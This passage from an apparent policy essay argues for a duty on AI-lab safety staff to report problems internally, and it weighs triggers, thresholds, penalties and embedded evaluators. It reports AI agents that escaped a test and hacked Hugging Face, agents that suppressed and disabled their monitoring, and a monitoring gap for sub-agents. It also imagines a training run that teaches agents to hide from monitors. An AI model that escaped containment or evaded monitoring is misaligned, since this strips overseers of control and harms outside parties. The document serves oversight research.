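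Safety staff often have no such rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, notes that there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation and that experts disagree about how probable the severe harms are. For example, no common standard sets what score on a test of weapons-making knowledge would mean a model is dangerous, and developers may use different tests. Each company also writes its own safety framework, so the same result could require new safeguards at one company and nothing at another.

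Safety staff also lack a defined group of peers to be compared with, which lawyers have through licensing and malpractice cases, because the safety field has no licence and few shared practices. Robinson wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague who had worked on aircraft or nuclear reactor safety.

This matters most when staff have to judge how dangerous something is. A tester doesn't need a theory of catastrophic risk to notice that the company's actions differ from what it published.

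### Four possible triggers

A duty to report could arise from a breach of law, a breach of the company's safety framework, a false statement about safety, or a serious danger that breaks no rule.

A duty to report breaches of law would be the closest to Part 205, and it would leave legislators, not individual researchers, to decide what companies may do. But few laws deal specifically with how a company trains or tests a model, and safety staff are badly placed to apply the general ones. In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When California sued OpenAI in November, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relied on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. A researcher who worried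 about the test in June could hardly have known that it might be a public nuisance. The state has yet to prove its allegations, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

A breach of the safety framework is easier to recognise, because staff can compare what the company does with a text. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers tell governments when their safety procedures fail or when they do not adopt them, and that they report near misses as well as actual harm. The proposal covers reports by companies, but an employee is often the first to know of these problems. For a large developer in California,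 this trigger mostly overlaps with a breach of law, because SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework. Elsewhere it would cover more than breaches of law. Like SB 53, though, it would give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

Staff can also identify a false statement about safety by comparing it with the facts, whether the company made it to the public, a regulator or its own directors. A duty to report such statements suits the people who sign safety reports, but it doesn't cover dangers the company has said nothing about.

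That leaves a "substantial and specific danger", the phrase from federal whistleblower law. *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008) concerned a police chief who had told a newspaper that her force was short of officers. To apply this standard, a federal appeals court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. These are harder to judge for a new kind of AI model than for a shortage of police officers.

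### Three cases at an invented developer

Pellam is an invented AI company in California, large enough for all of SB 53 to apply.

In its published report on a new model, Pellam says its tests found that the model gave no significant help with biological weapons. Pellam ran three tests. The model did badly in two, but it scored 61% in the third, where the testers gave it better tools. Pellam's staff usually start to worry at 50%. A manager left the third test out of the report because he thought it was badly designed, but the tester who ran it disagrees.

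The false statement trigger fits this case best, since the published sentence is misleading about one of the three tests. It is less clear whether the sentence broke the law, because SB 53's ban on false statements exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith, and the manager might qualify. Pellam has broken its framework only if it promised to publish every result. A score of 61% does not by itself show that anyone could make a weapon with the model's help. Pellam can easily fix the misleading statement by publishing the third result along with its reasons for discounting it.

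Gitau and colleagues mention a subtler problem, evaluations whose structure predictably understates what a model can do. These would be harder to catch, since every sentence in the published report could be true. The reporting duty therefore has to cover misleading statements as well as false ones.

In the second case, Pellam promises in its framework to monitor everything its internal AI agents do to its code. An engineer finds that the monitoring doesn't record the actions of agents started by other agents, which make up 17% of all agent actions. Real monitoring systems have had similar gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one person from METR spent three weeks in 2026 testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. METR found a bug that left the work of agents started by other agents unmonitored, and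 Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

Pellam has plainly broken its framework, and therefore SB 53. If it also tells the state or the public that it complies, it has made a false statement. A 17% gap in monitoring with no known harm is probably not a specific danger. A ten-minute log failure would also break the promise to monitor everything, so the duty needs a materiality test. Staff would have to report a breach only if it would change a reasonable reader's view of how well the company controls its models.

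In the third case, Pellam plans a ten-week training run that will reward agents for finishing long tasks on a computer network, with fewer restrictions than before. A researcher thinks the run will teach them to hide their activity from the monitoring system. The framework requires tests only on finished models. The researcher puts the chance of a serious accident at one in twenty, while colleagues she respects give estimates from one in a thousand to one in five.

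Pellam has broken no specific rule and made no false statement. Courts might treat reckless testing as a public nuisance if they accept California's argument against OpenAI, but she cannot know whether they will. Only the danger trigger could apply. The harm might be grave and might come within weeks, so two of the three factors in *Chambers* favour reporting. The third is how likely the harm is, which nobody at Pellam can determine.

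| | Missing test result | Gap in monitoring | Dangerous training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of law | Probably, unless the manager acted reasonably and in good faith | Yes, under SB 53 | No specific law applies |
| Breach of the safety framework | Only if Pellam promised to publish all results | Yes | No |
| False statement about safety | Yes | Yes, if Pellam claims to comply | No |
| Substantial and specific danger | Doubtful | Probably not | Arguable |

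A duty without the danger trigger would be much easier to apply, but it would handle only two of the three cases and miss the one that could do the most harm. Including all four triggers makes sense if the danger trigger has a different standard of certainty from the others.

Even all four would leave out a good deal. Robinson's main complaint was that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", and he argued that the remedy lay more in their culture than in specific rules or new laws. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework, so he knew what it did and did not require. But his complaint is too general to count as a specific danger, because the duty is for people who can point to a particular result, system or plan.

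### How sure a person would have to be

Part 205's threshold is "reasonably likely" and Model Rule 1.13's is "knows", and some invented numbers show how much depends on the choice. Suppose that in one year Pellam's safety staff come across 1,100 signs of a possible breach or false statement, and that 60 of them are real:

| Strength of the evidence | Signs | Real problems | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
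| Almost certain (95%) | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Probable (70%) | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Possible (20%) | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Remote (1%) | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |

If staff had to report only what they knew, they would report the 20 signs in the top row. If "reasonably likely" means a chance of at least 20%, they would report 100 signs, half of them false alarms.

Most of these reports should never reach the board. Suppose the safety officer fixes four out of five real problems and can show the person who reported it that nine out of ten false alarms are harmless. The rest go to the directors (rounded to whole numbers):

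| A person must report what they | Real problems the officer hears of | False alarms the officer hears of | Real problems that reach the board | False alarms that reach the board | Real problems nobody has to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know | 19 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 41 |
| Think more likely than not | 40 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 20 |
| Think reasonably likely | 50 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

At the lowest threshold, the board would receive 15 reports a year, five of them mistaken. That seems an acceptable burden for seeing ten unresolved problems instead of four. Most of the benefit would come before reports reach the board, because the officer would hear of 31 more real problems and fix about 25 of them.

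The result depends on staff judging the evidence reasonably well. If fear of punishment led them to also report one in ten of the remote signs, the officer would receive 100 more reports, 99 of them false. The board would then get about 15 false alarms for every ten real problems, and might stop reading the reports carefully.

"Reasonably likely" therefore seems the better threshold for the three triggers that compare the company's conduct with a text. But the rule should drop Part 205's double negative, because safety staff would nearly always find someone competent who was not worried. The test could instead be what a careful person in the same job would have concluded from the same evidence, which is close to what Koniak and colleagues wanted for lawyers.

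An awareness standard is also hard to apply because much of the evidence is in logs too long for anyone to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that when METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose findings were often wrong or incomplete. It would be unfair to punish an employee for missing a line in millions of pages. But someone who knows that the monitoring system has flagged an agent's behaviour and decides not to look should count as aware of what the alert would have shown.

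The danger trigger needs a different test from "reasonably likely", because a danger can be serious even when the harm is unlikely. A 2% chance of killing 1,000 people means 20 deaths on average, while a 50% chance of killing ten people means five. The researcher at Pellam should not have to think an accident reasonably likely before she reports a one-in-twenty chance of a very bad one.

An outside standard would not work either while estimates of the danger run from one in a thousand to one in five. The duty should therefore depend on what the researcher actually believes. If she thinks the run poses a substantial and specific danger, she must tell the safety officer once. Punishments would be rare, because it would be hard to prove what a silent researcher had believed. But a researcher who told friends that the run was reckless and told the officer nothing would have broken the rule. Lawyers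 wanted a test of actual belief in Part 205 so that they would have to report less. In AI safety, the same test could lead to more reports, because her colleagues' calm would not excuse a researcher from reporting an unusual worry or justify telling her to keep quiet.

### Who would receive the report

Charnock and colleagues compare several ways of handling an unresolved finding by an evaluator working inside a developer: having no formal procedure, or reporting the finding to a senior employee responsible for safety, to an oversight body such as the board, or to the government. They recommend reporting to the last three in turn, and leave open which criteria should trigger each step. The steps inside the company would suit employees too.

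The senior employee would have the chief legal officer's role under Part 205. Charnock and colleagues give Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer as an example, and would make this person formally accountable for the company's response. An officer outside the team in question can order a fix the same day, but is still an employee and may play down an awkward finding or lack the standing to insist on an expensive remedy.

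A committee of staff would be harder for one executive to pressure. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, and Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in 2025 the company said it had brought all its safety governance under this group. The group's leaders serve one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Like the rotation of audit partners, this limits familiarity, but it also means that the person who receives a report may soon need a new job from the executives it embarrasses. Under the framework OpenAI published that year, the group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. The group's technical knowledge would make it a good adviser to the officer, but management would still control a report that went no further than the group.

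The next step up the ladder should therefore be independent directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to the audit committee that receives a lawyer's report. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent committee of the board, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Together with the full board, it can delay a model's release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Fortune (2025) reported that California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI change its corporate structure in October 2025. This should make it harder for the company to abandon the arrangement.

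The committee as OpenAI described it has two limits. First, the company's leaders brief it on the safety tests for major releases, so it could easily end up like Pellam's readers, who had two test results out of three. A reporting duty on staff would give the committee a second source. Second, the announcement mentions a power to delay releases, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models that OpenAI had not released. Pellam's researcher would need directors who could stop a training run, or stop the company from using a model internally.

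Charnock and colleagues name Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, alongside OpenAI's committee, as a possible place to send serious concerns. The trust is further removed from company decisions than the committee. As Anthropic described it in 2023, its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority, although a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Choosing directors gives the trustees great influence over several years, but little over an imminent release. A report should therefore go first to the directors, with a copy to the trust so that it can follow how the directors it appointed respond.

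For developers without such a body, the law could use the same fallbacks as Part 205, ending with the full board. Directors also have to understand the reports they receive. Kolt and colleagues say a government body that receives safety information must be able to keep secrets, understand the technology, act on what it learns and stay impartial. An audit committee of retired finance executives might have independence and authority but not technical knowledge. It would need money to hire its own experts, as Sarbanes-Oxley already provides for audit committees.

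The law should also say which body must receive a report first. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that in October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed published an open letter to the company's board, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI says they had mishandled sensitive information and denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that one of them, Mikita Balesni, believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Whoever is right, when a letter goes to four bodies at once, each can easily leave it to another to answer.

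Embedded evaluators could also receive reports, since they work in the same building and know the systems, but they are not yet a reliable channel. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to, so an employee with a concern might not be among them.

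### What answer the company would owe, and how soon

Part 205 lets a lawyer stop after an "appropriate response". For safety staff, an adequate answer could take one of three forms:

1. The safety officer explains, with evidence, why there was no breach, misleading statement or danger.
2. The company has fixed the problem, checked that the fix works and corrected anything misleading that it published.
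3. The independent directors have decided to accept a danger that breaks no rule, and have given the person who reported it their reasons in writing.

Requiring the directors to accept the danger in their own names would take the place of the arguable defence in Part 205, because a developer could almost always find an expert to call a training run arguably safe. The requirement would make the directors responsible for the choice. They would not be allowed to accept a breach of law or a false statement in this way.

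The person who made the report would judge whether the officer's answer was adequate, as a lawyer does. The duty would end when the directors accepted the danger, however strongly that person disagreed. One researcher's estimate should not be enough to stop a project that the directors have properly considered.

The timetable has to be much faster than SB 53's quarterly reports to directors. One that might work is:

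1. Safety staff report to the officer within one working day of finding the evidence or forming the belief.
2. The officer answers within five working days. If the investigation needs longer, the officer may take five more, but must say what the company is doing in the meantime.
3. If the answer is inadequate or late, the person who reported must go to the independent directors within two working days. As under Part 205, they may go there directly if the officer is involved in the problem.
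4. The directors decide within five working days.

The whole procedure would take at most 13 working days, or 18 with the extension. Anthropic fixed its monitoring bug quickly, which suggests that five days is ample for some technical faults. Five days may be too short for a dispute over whether a test was sound, since settling it could mean running the test again.

A deadline for answering a report would not be enough if the company could release the model before the deadline passed. So a company that has received a report should not release the model concerned, start the disputed training run or give its internal agents wider access until it has answered the report adequately or the directors have seen it. These limits have to cover internal use, or a company could use the model on its own systems while the report was pending.

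A stricter rule would stop the work until the directors had decided. With 15 reports a year, each causing a five-day delay, Pellam could lose up to 75 working days, a third of them to false alarms. Few companies would tolerate that, and colleagues would soon resent anyone who reported. Requiring the directors only to read the report before they allow the work to go ahead would usually take one meeting. They might skim it the evening before a launch, but they could not later deny having been told.

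None of these deadlines suits an emergency. The California Attorney General says the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company days later. Anyone who sees an agent operating outside its test should immediately tell a person who can shut it down, and write the report afterwards. But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. If that is true, there was time for a report to reach the directors.

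Pellam's monitoring gap would probably go no further than the safety officer, because the engineer could show exactly what was missing and the fix is routine. The missing test result might reach the directors if the officer sided with the manager. The concern about the training run would almost certainly reach them, since nobody lower down could prove the researcher right or wrong. If she reported it in the first week of the ten-week run, she would have the directors' decision by the fourth week, even with the extension.

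## The penalties, protection and independence the duty would need

A lawyer who breaks Part 205 can lose the right to practise before the SEC, and auditors who failed to report illegal acts have accepted suspensions of up to ten years. Such penalties still apply when the person changes employer. Safety researchers have no licence to lose, so if Pellam, the invented developer, dismissed a tester for hiding a bad result, another developer could hire her the following week, perhaps without learning why she had left. A reporting duty for safety staff would need some other penalty.

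### Five substitutes for a licence

**A fine on the individual.** In California the attorney general, who already enforces SB 53 against companies, would be the natural person to collect it. A fine could reach an employee whose silence suited the employer, but it would have to be very large to outweigh what some researchers risk by speaking. Suppose a researcher thinks that reporting carries a 10% chance of losing her job and, with it, $1 million in shares she has not yet earned. Reporting then costs her $100,000 on average. If there is a 5% chance that anyone would discover her silence, only a fine above $2 million would make silence the worse bet. If legal protection cut the chance of losing her job from 10% to 1%, a fine of $200,000 would be enough. Good protection is therefore worth as much as a tenfold increase in the fine, and it doesn't frighten people away from safety work. (The sum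 ignores conscience, which leads some people to report with no penalty at all.)

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) comes close to making the duty a term of employment. The company expects staff to raise concerns in a timely way through set channels and managers to escalate them promptly, and it promises to protect anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Because the employer enforces such a policy, it works well when a supervisor hides a problem from the company, but badly when the company's leaders, who decide whether to discipline anyone, would rather not know about a problem.

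**A duty on the company to require reports.** A law could make each developer write the duty into safety staff's contracts, log the reports and take unresolved ones to the directors. The attorney general would enforce the law against the company. California's case against OpenAI shows that the state is willing to sue a developer. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that the act counts as large. A developer might treat that as a cost of doing business.

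**A duty on one named officer.** Sarbanes-Oxley makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, criticises AI developers for reporting on their own safety with no personal liability for misrepresentation, and would extend personal certification to them. A similar rule for internal reports could require the senior safety officer to certify every quarter that each report has either received an adequate answer or gone to the directors. A regulator or prosecutor would then have one identifiable person and one signed document. The officer might prefer to hear about few problems, but that would be difficult if staff had their own duty to report.

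Safety staff have no professional body. If they had one, other researchers would judge whether members had acted properly, and over time their decisions could supply the shared standards that the field lacks. But expulsion would matter only if the law or employers required membership. A lawyer, for example, can leave the American Bar Association and keep practising, because the state grants the licence.

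| | Who enforces it | What the employee could lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fine | Attorney general or another regulator | Money | Silence is hard to discover and prove |
| Term of employment | The employer | The job | The employer can ignore a breach that suits it |
| Duty on the company | Attorney general | The job, if the company enforces the term | Small fines, and compliance on paper |
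| Duty on a named officer | Regulator or prosecutor | The officer risks fines or a ban from the role | The officer depends on what staff say |
| Professional body | The body's own members | Membership | No effect unless membership is compulsory |

The most workable arrangement probably combines several of these. The law would require the company to make reporting a term of employment, and would make the safety officer personally liable for burying a report or punishing the person who made it. Ordinary staff would be fined only for deliberate concealment, such as the Pellam tester's false "no" when the signers asked her whether the safety report left anything out. Honest misjudgements would at most be a matter for their employer.

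### If colleagues stop writing things down

Lawyers argued that a duty to tell the SEC would make managers confide in them less. A reporting duty could cause the same problem for safety staff inside their own company. If a safety researcher is in a team chat, an engineer who writes there that the monitoring "seems broken again" may set off a formal procedure. After this has happened once or twice, engineers may talk by phone instead, and managers may stop inviting the researcher to planning meetings.

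No developer has tried a duty of this kind, so the evidence is indirect. Charnock and colleagues warn of a related effect from outside evaluators, whose presence may lead staff to censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators cannot see. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak is a party to the dispute over the dismissals. If he is right, though, the dismissals caused the fear, since no law required anyone to report. That is more a reason to strengthen protection than to reject a duty.

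The harm from secrecy depends on how many problems staff would have reported without a duty. Pellam's safety staff come across 60 real problems a year, and a duty to report any problem that seems reasonably likely would cover 50 of them. If staff would have reported 35 anyway, the duty helps unless colleagues hide more than 30% of the problems from them. If staff would have reported 45 anyway, hiding just over 10% would cancel the benefit. The duty would therefore help most at companies where people keep quiet, but managers there may also be the most inclined to hide things.

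Secrecy would hinder some reports more than others. Pellam's tester ran the missing biology test herself, and the engineer found the monitoring gap in the system's records, so neither needed colleagues to confide in them. The researcher who worried about the training run knew about it only because colleagues had told her their plans. Safety staff should therefore have a right to see plans for new models and large training runs, and the company should need a safety officer's signature before it goes ahead. Managers could still leave researchers out of informal conversations, but they could not withhold the plan itself.

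Lawsuits create a stronger reason to write less. A tester's report to a safety officer usually lacks the legal privilege that often keeps outsiders from obtaining a lawyer's report to the general counsel. If Pellam were sued after an accident, its opponents would first ask for the log of 100 reports a year. In-house lawyers raised the same fear about the records required by the SEC's original proposal, and the SEC dropped that requirement. A developer's lawyers might tell staff to report by phone, or route every report through the legal department to make it privileged.

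A legislature could reduce this incentive by barring private plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, while letting them prove the underlying facts in other ways. Section 10A is a partial precedent because it protects an audit firm from private lawsuits over what it tells the SEC. People harmed by an accident would then lose the clearest proof that the company had been warned. Regulators should still have access to the log, because otherwise nobody outside the company could check whether the duty worked.

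### Who takes the blame

A duty could also give companies someone to blame. Suppose the Pellam engineer notices that monitoring misses 17% of agent actions and says nothing. An agent then does serious damage that full monitoring would have caught. Pellam could tell the attorney general that it had a clear rule and trained its staff, but one engineer failed to follow the rule.

The law could remove most of the advantage in this by treating the company as knowing whatever its registered safety staff know, a question SB 53 leaves open. If Pellam then blamed the engineer for knowing about the gap, it would be admitting that it knew too. The law should also say that an employee's failure to report is no defence for the company.

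Employees also need proof that they reported. Keeping a private copy of the report could break confidentiality rules and give the company a reason to dismiss them. The reporting system should therefore issue a dated receipt without technical details, and the independent directors' own staff should hold the full report where managers cannot edit it.

### How much cover a duty gives

The usual reply to these objections is that a duty protects people who report, because they had no choice. It probably does protect their everyday relations at work, particularly if reports are common, since one more is routine at a company that receives 100 a year.

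The duty protects employees much less in court. Part 205 applied to Sanford Wadler, and Bio-Rad still dismissed him after he went to the audit committee. In *Balla*, the Illinois Supreme Court even treated a lawyer's professional duty as a reason to refuse him protection. A new law would have to state that the duty adds to an employee's right to sue for retaliation, and that this right covers reports made as part of the job.

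How well the legal duty excuses a reporter in her colleagues' eyes also depends on the reason for the report. An engineer who compares a monitoring system with the company's framework can point to the text and say that anyone would have had to report the difference. The researcher who fears the training run can point only to her own belief, because the duty to report danger depends on what she actually thinks. Her colleagues will know that she accused them of recklessness because she believed it. Joint reports would help, because three people who share a concern are harder to single out. Someone who reports alone needs protection much more than the excuse that the law required the report.

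Protection could take effect before any lawsuit. For a year after a report, the company could need the independent directors' consent to dismiss the person who made it or cut their pay. The person's shares could also keep vesting, or being earned, until any dispute over a dismissal ends. CNBC's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* reported that, after the 2024 dispute over those agreements, OpenAI told former staff it would not cancel shares that had already vested. A researcher who loses her job may still lose her unvested shares, which made up the whole cost of speaking in the earlier calculation.

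### The auditors' independence rules applied to staff

A protected employee is still an employee. Applying the main independence rules for auditors to safety staff shows how far they are from the auditor's position:

| | Rule for an auditor | Position of a safety employee | Closest a developer could come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | May not work for the client | Works for the developer | Safety staff answer to an officer whom only the independent directors can remove |
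| Equity | May not own any shares in the client | Often holds shares worth a large part of total pay | Pay safety staff in cash, or let directors set a fixed schedule for selling shares |
| Reviewing one's own work | May not audit systems or figures the firm produced | May test a safeguard that they or their team built | Separate the people who test from the people who build |
| Who sets pay | The audit committee sets the fee, which may not depend on the result | Managers set pay and promotion | Directors approve the pay of senior safety staff, and nobody on the team earns a bonus for a launch |
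| Later jobs | The firm loses the client if someone from the audit takes a senior finance post there too soon | May move to a product team or a rival at any time | A waiting period before joining a team the person has assessed |

Reviewing one's own work is the easiest problem to fix, at least at a large company, because it only requires separate teams. Pay is harder to fix, since executives control the budget that the directors approve. Waiting periods would be harder on AI researchers than on auditors. An accountant has thousands of possible employers, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a long ban could leave a researcher with nowhere to work.

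Safety staff who own shares in their company have a financial interest in the results of their own tests. If a researcher holds $3 million in shares and a month's delay would reduce the company's value by 1%, reporting a problem that causes the delay costs her $30,000. Her shares also give her a reason to prevent accidents that would ruin the company. But that incentive covers only harm to the company, and much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on other people.

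Even with all the changes in the last column, a safety employee would fail the employment rule. She would also fail the SEC's general test for auditors, because a reasonable investor who knew the facts would not think her capable of impartial judgement about her own employer. Employees cannot be independent in that sense, but with enough protection they can bring bad news to the directors, as an in-house lawyer does. Someone else has to vouch for the company to the public.

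### The terms that evaluators have obtained

Embedded evaluators are the most likely candidates for that job. Other industries already have inspectors working inside companies. Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant and that a federal bank regulator keeps staff inside the largest banks. Those inspectors work for the government and don't need the company's permission to be there, whereas evaluators at AI developers have only the access each company agrees to give them.

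METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026, a one-off arrangement with one evaluator, set the pattern for later exercises. OpenAI first brought evaluators in after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher planned to spend two days on site, and OpenAI then agreed to two more visits, for six days in all. On 22 October, METR published a report on a further exercise, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to The Wall Street Journal, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

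Both companies' chief executives had promised more than this in September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have editorial independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people as saying that, as late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

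Anthropic then announced a broad agreement with METR (Reuters, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower agreements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave; and Goodfire, which analyses their internal workings.

| | People and time | Access | Publication | Source |
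|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Three people, six days | Could not query the model involved or directly reach infrastructure data | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the agreed account of scope and terms | Charnock and colleagues |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto. It may require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | Reuters |
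| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | thezvi |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | Six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | thezvi |

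The agreements also differ in whom evaluators may talk to. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except for listed categories. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company would therefore know before such an employee could tell Apollo about a problem that managers had dismissed.

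Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also noted that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list. The blogger thezvi thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord, which OpenAI says they support, but fall well short of the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He also notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the check a reporting duty would most need.

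### Who may redact a finding

A company cannot edit its auditor's opinion, though it can change the accounts so that the auditor approves them. AI evaluators have a harder problem, because a useful report has to describe evidence that may be a trade secret, and the information they most need can be what developers guard most closely. Model architecture is the clearest case, since it partly determines whether people can follow a model's reasoning. Anthropic withholds architecture from METR because it considers the risk of leaks too high. At OpenAI, safety researchers had been arguing internally against designs that make a model's reasoning harder to see.

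Evaluators' control over their own reports varies widely. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval and can publicly challenge redactions. METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights and employee-like access. Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work. That is reasonable, but the company also decides when an evaluator is ready to publish without its approval.

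Charnock and colleagues propose a common rule under which evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control. Developers could correct factual errors and redact sensitive information, but could not remove findings for being unfavourable. Evaluators would state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. Developers would publish their own responses, with reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

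Part of this already happens. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let METR publish without their approval. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This works somewhat like an auditor's opinion, because it helps outsiders judge how far to trust a document whose evidence they cannot see. But it covers only the evidence METR received. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses part of an Anthropic report, says that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

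Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not what it was. This resembles a lawyer's noisy withdrawal and might be about as awkward for the company.

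### Are the evaluators independent?

Evaluators pass more of the auditors' tests than employees do, but not all of them. They meet the employment rule because they work for someone else. It is less clear that they meet the rule against reviewing one's own work, under which an audit firm that helped a client build its accounting system could not then audit that client. Apollo previously helped stress-test the training methods that OpenAI designed to prevent models from scheming, and will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine their controls. Goodfire will help debug OpenAI's training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which may be valuable but is closer to consulting.

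The developer also chooses its evaluators, as managers once chose their auditors. An audit firm fears losing a client's fees, but METR, a nonprofit that raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, probably has more reason to fear losing access, without which it could not do this work. A developer that disliked a report could decline to renew the agreement without giving a reason. Part of the remedy is to announce who is evaluating which company, for how long and on what terms, so that outsiders notice when an evaluator stops working with a company.

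An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer later also has a reason to soften a report on it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should rotate between reviews, disclose conflicts of interest and wait before joining a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Some of these rules also serve the companies' own interests. One measure under discussion would have stopped an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to keep secrets from leaking, and a wait before joining a rival mainly does the same. The public has more interest in a wait before joining the assessed company, because it reduces the evaluator's incentive to soften a report.

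Charnock and colleagues would not exclude everyone with past ties to a developer, because too few people have the necessary skills. An evaluator who used to work at one may also know where to look.

### Taking an evaluator's finding further

If Anthropic had declined to fix what METR found in March, METR would apparently have had no agreed procedure for taking the matter further. The steps that Charnock and colleagues recommend, from a senior safety employee to the board and in exceptional cases to the government, would provide one.

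The government would receive a largely unredacted report written for it. The agreement would set out in advance how serious a case must be to report, which agency would receive the report and what the company could still withhold. But Charnock and colleagues leave reporting to the government out of their starting recommendations, because a developer that invites evaluators voluntarily may stop inviting them if they can report it. Auditors don't face this risk, because a listed company must have an audit.

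Escalation to the board works only if the directors can act on it. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Zico Kolter, chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, as saying that the committee has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that its requests for more information have delayed others. Kolter said the committee had met no pushback. The campaign group welcomes this but still sees warning signs that OpenAI's nonprofit may not be exercising enough independent oversight. It adds that little is known about when and why the committee used its power.

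An evaluator on a short visit may never learn whether the company fixed the problem. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a continuous presence, which also removes the gaps between reviews. Long stays bring back the familiarity problem, so they suggest having non-embedded staff from the evaluator's organisation review the findings.

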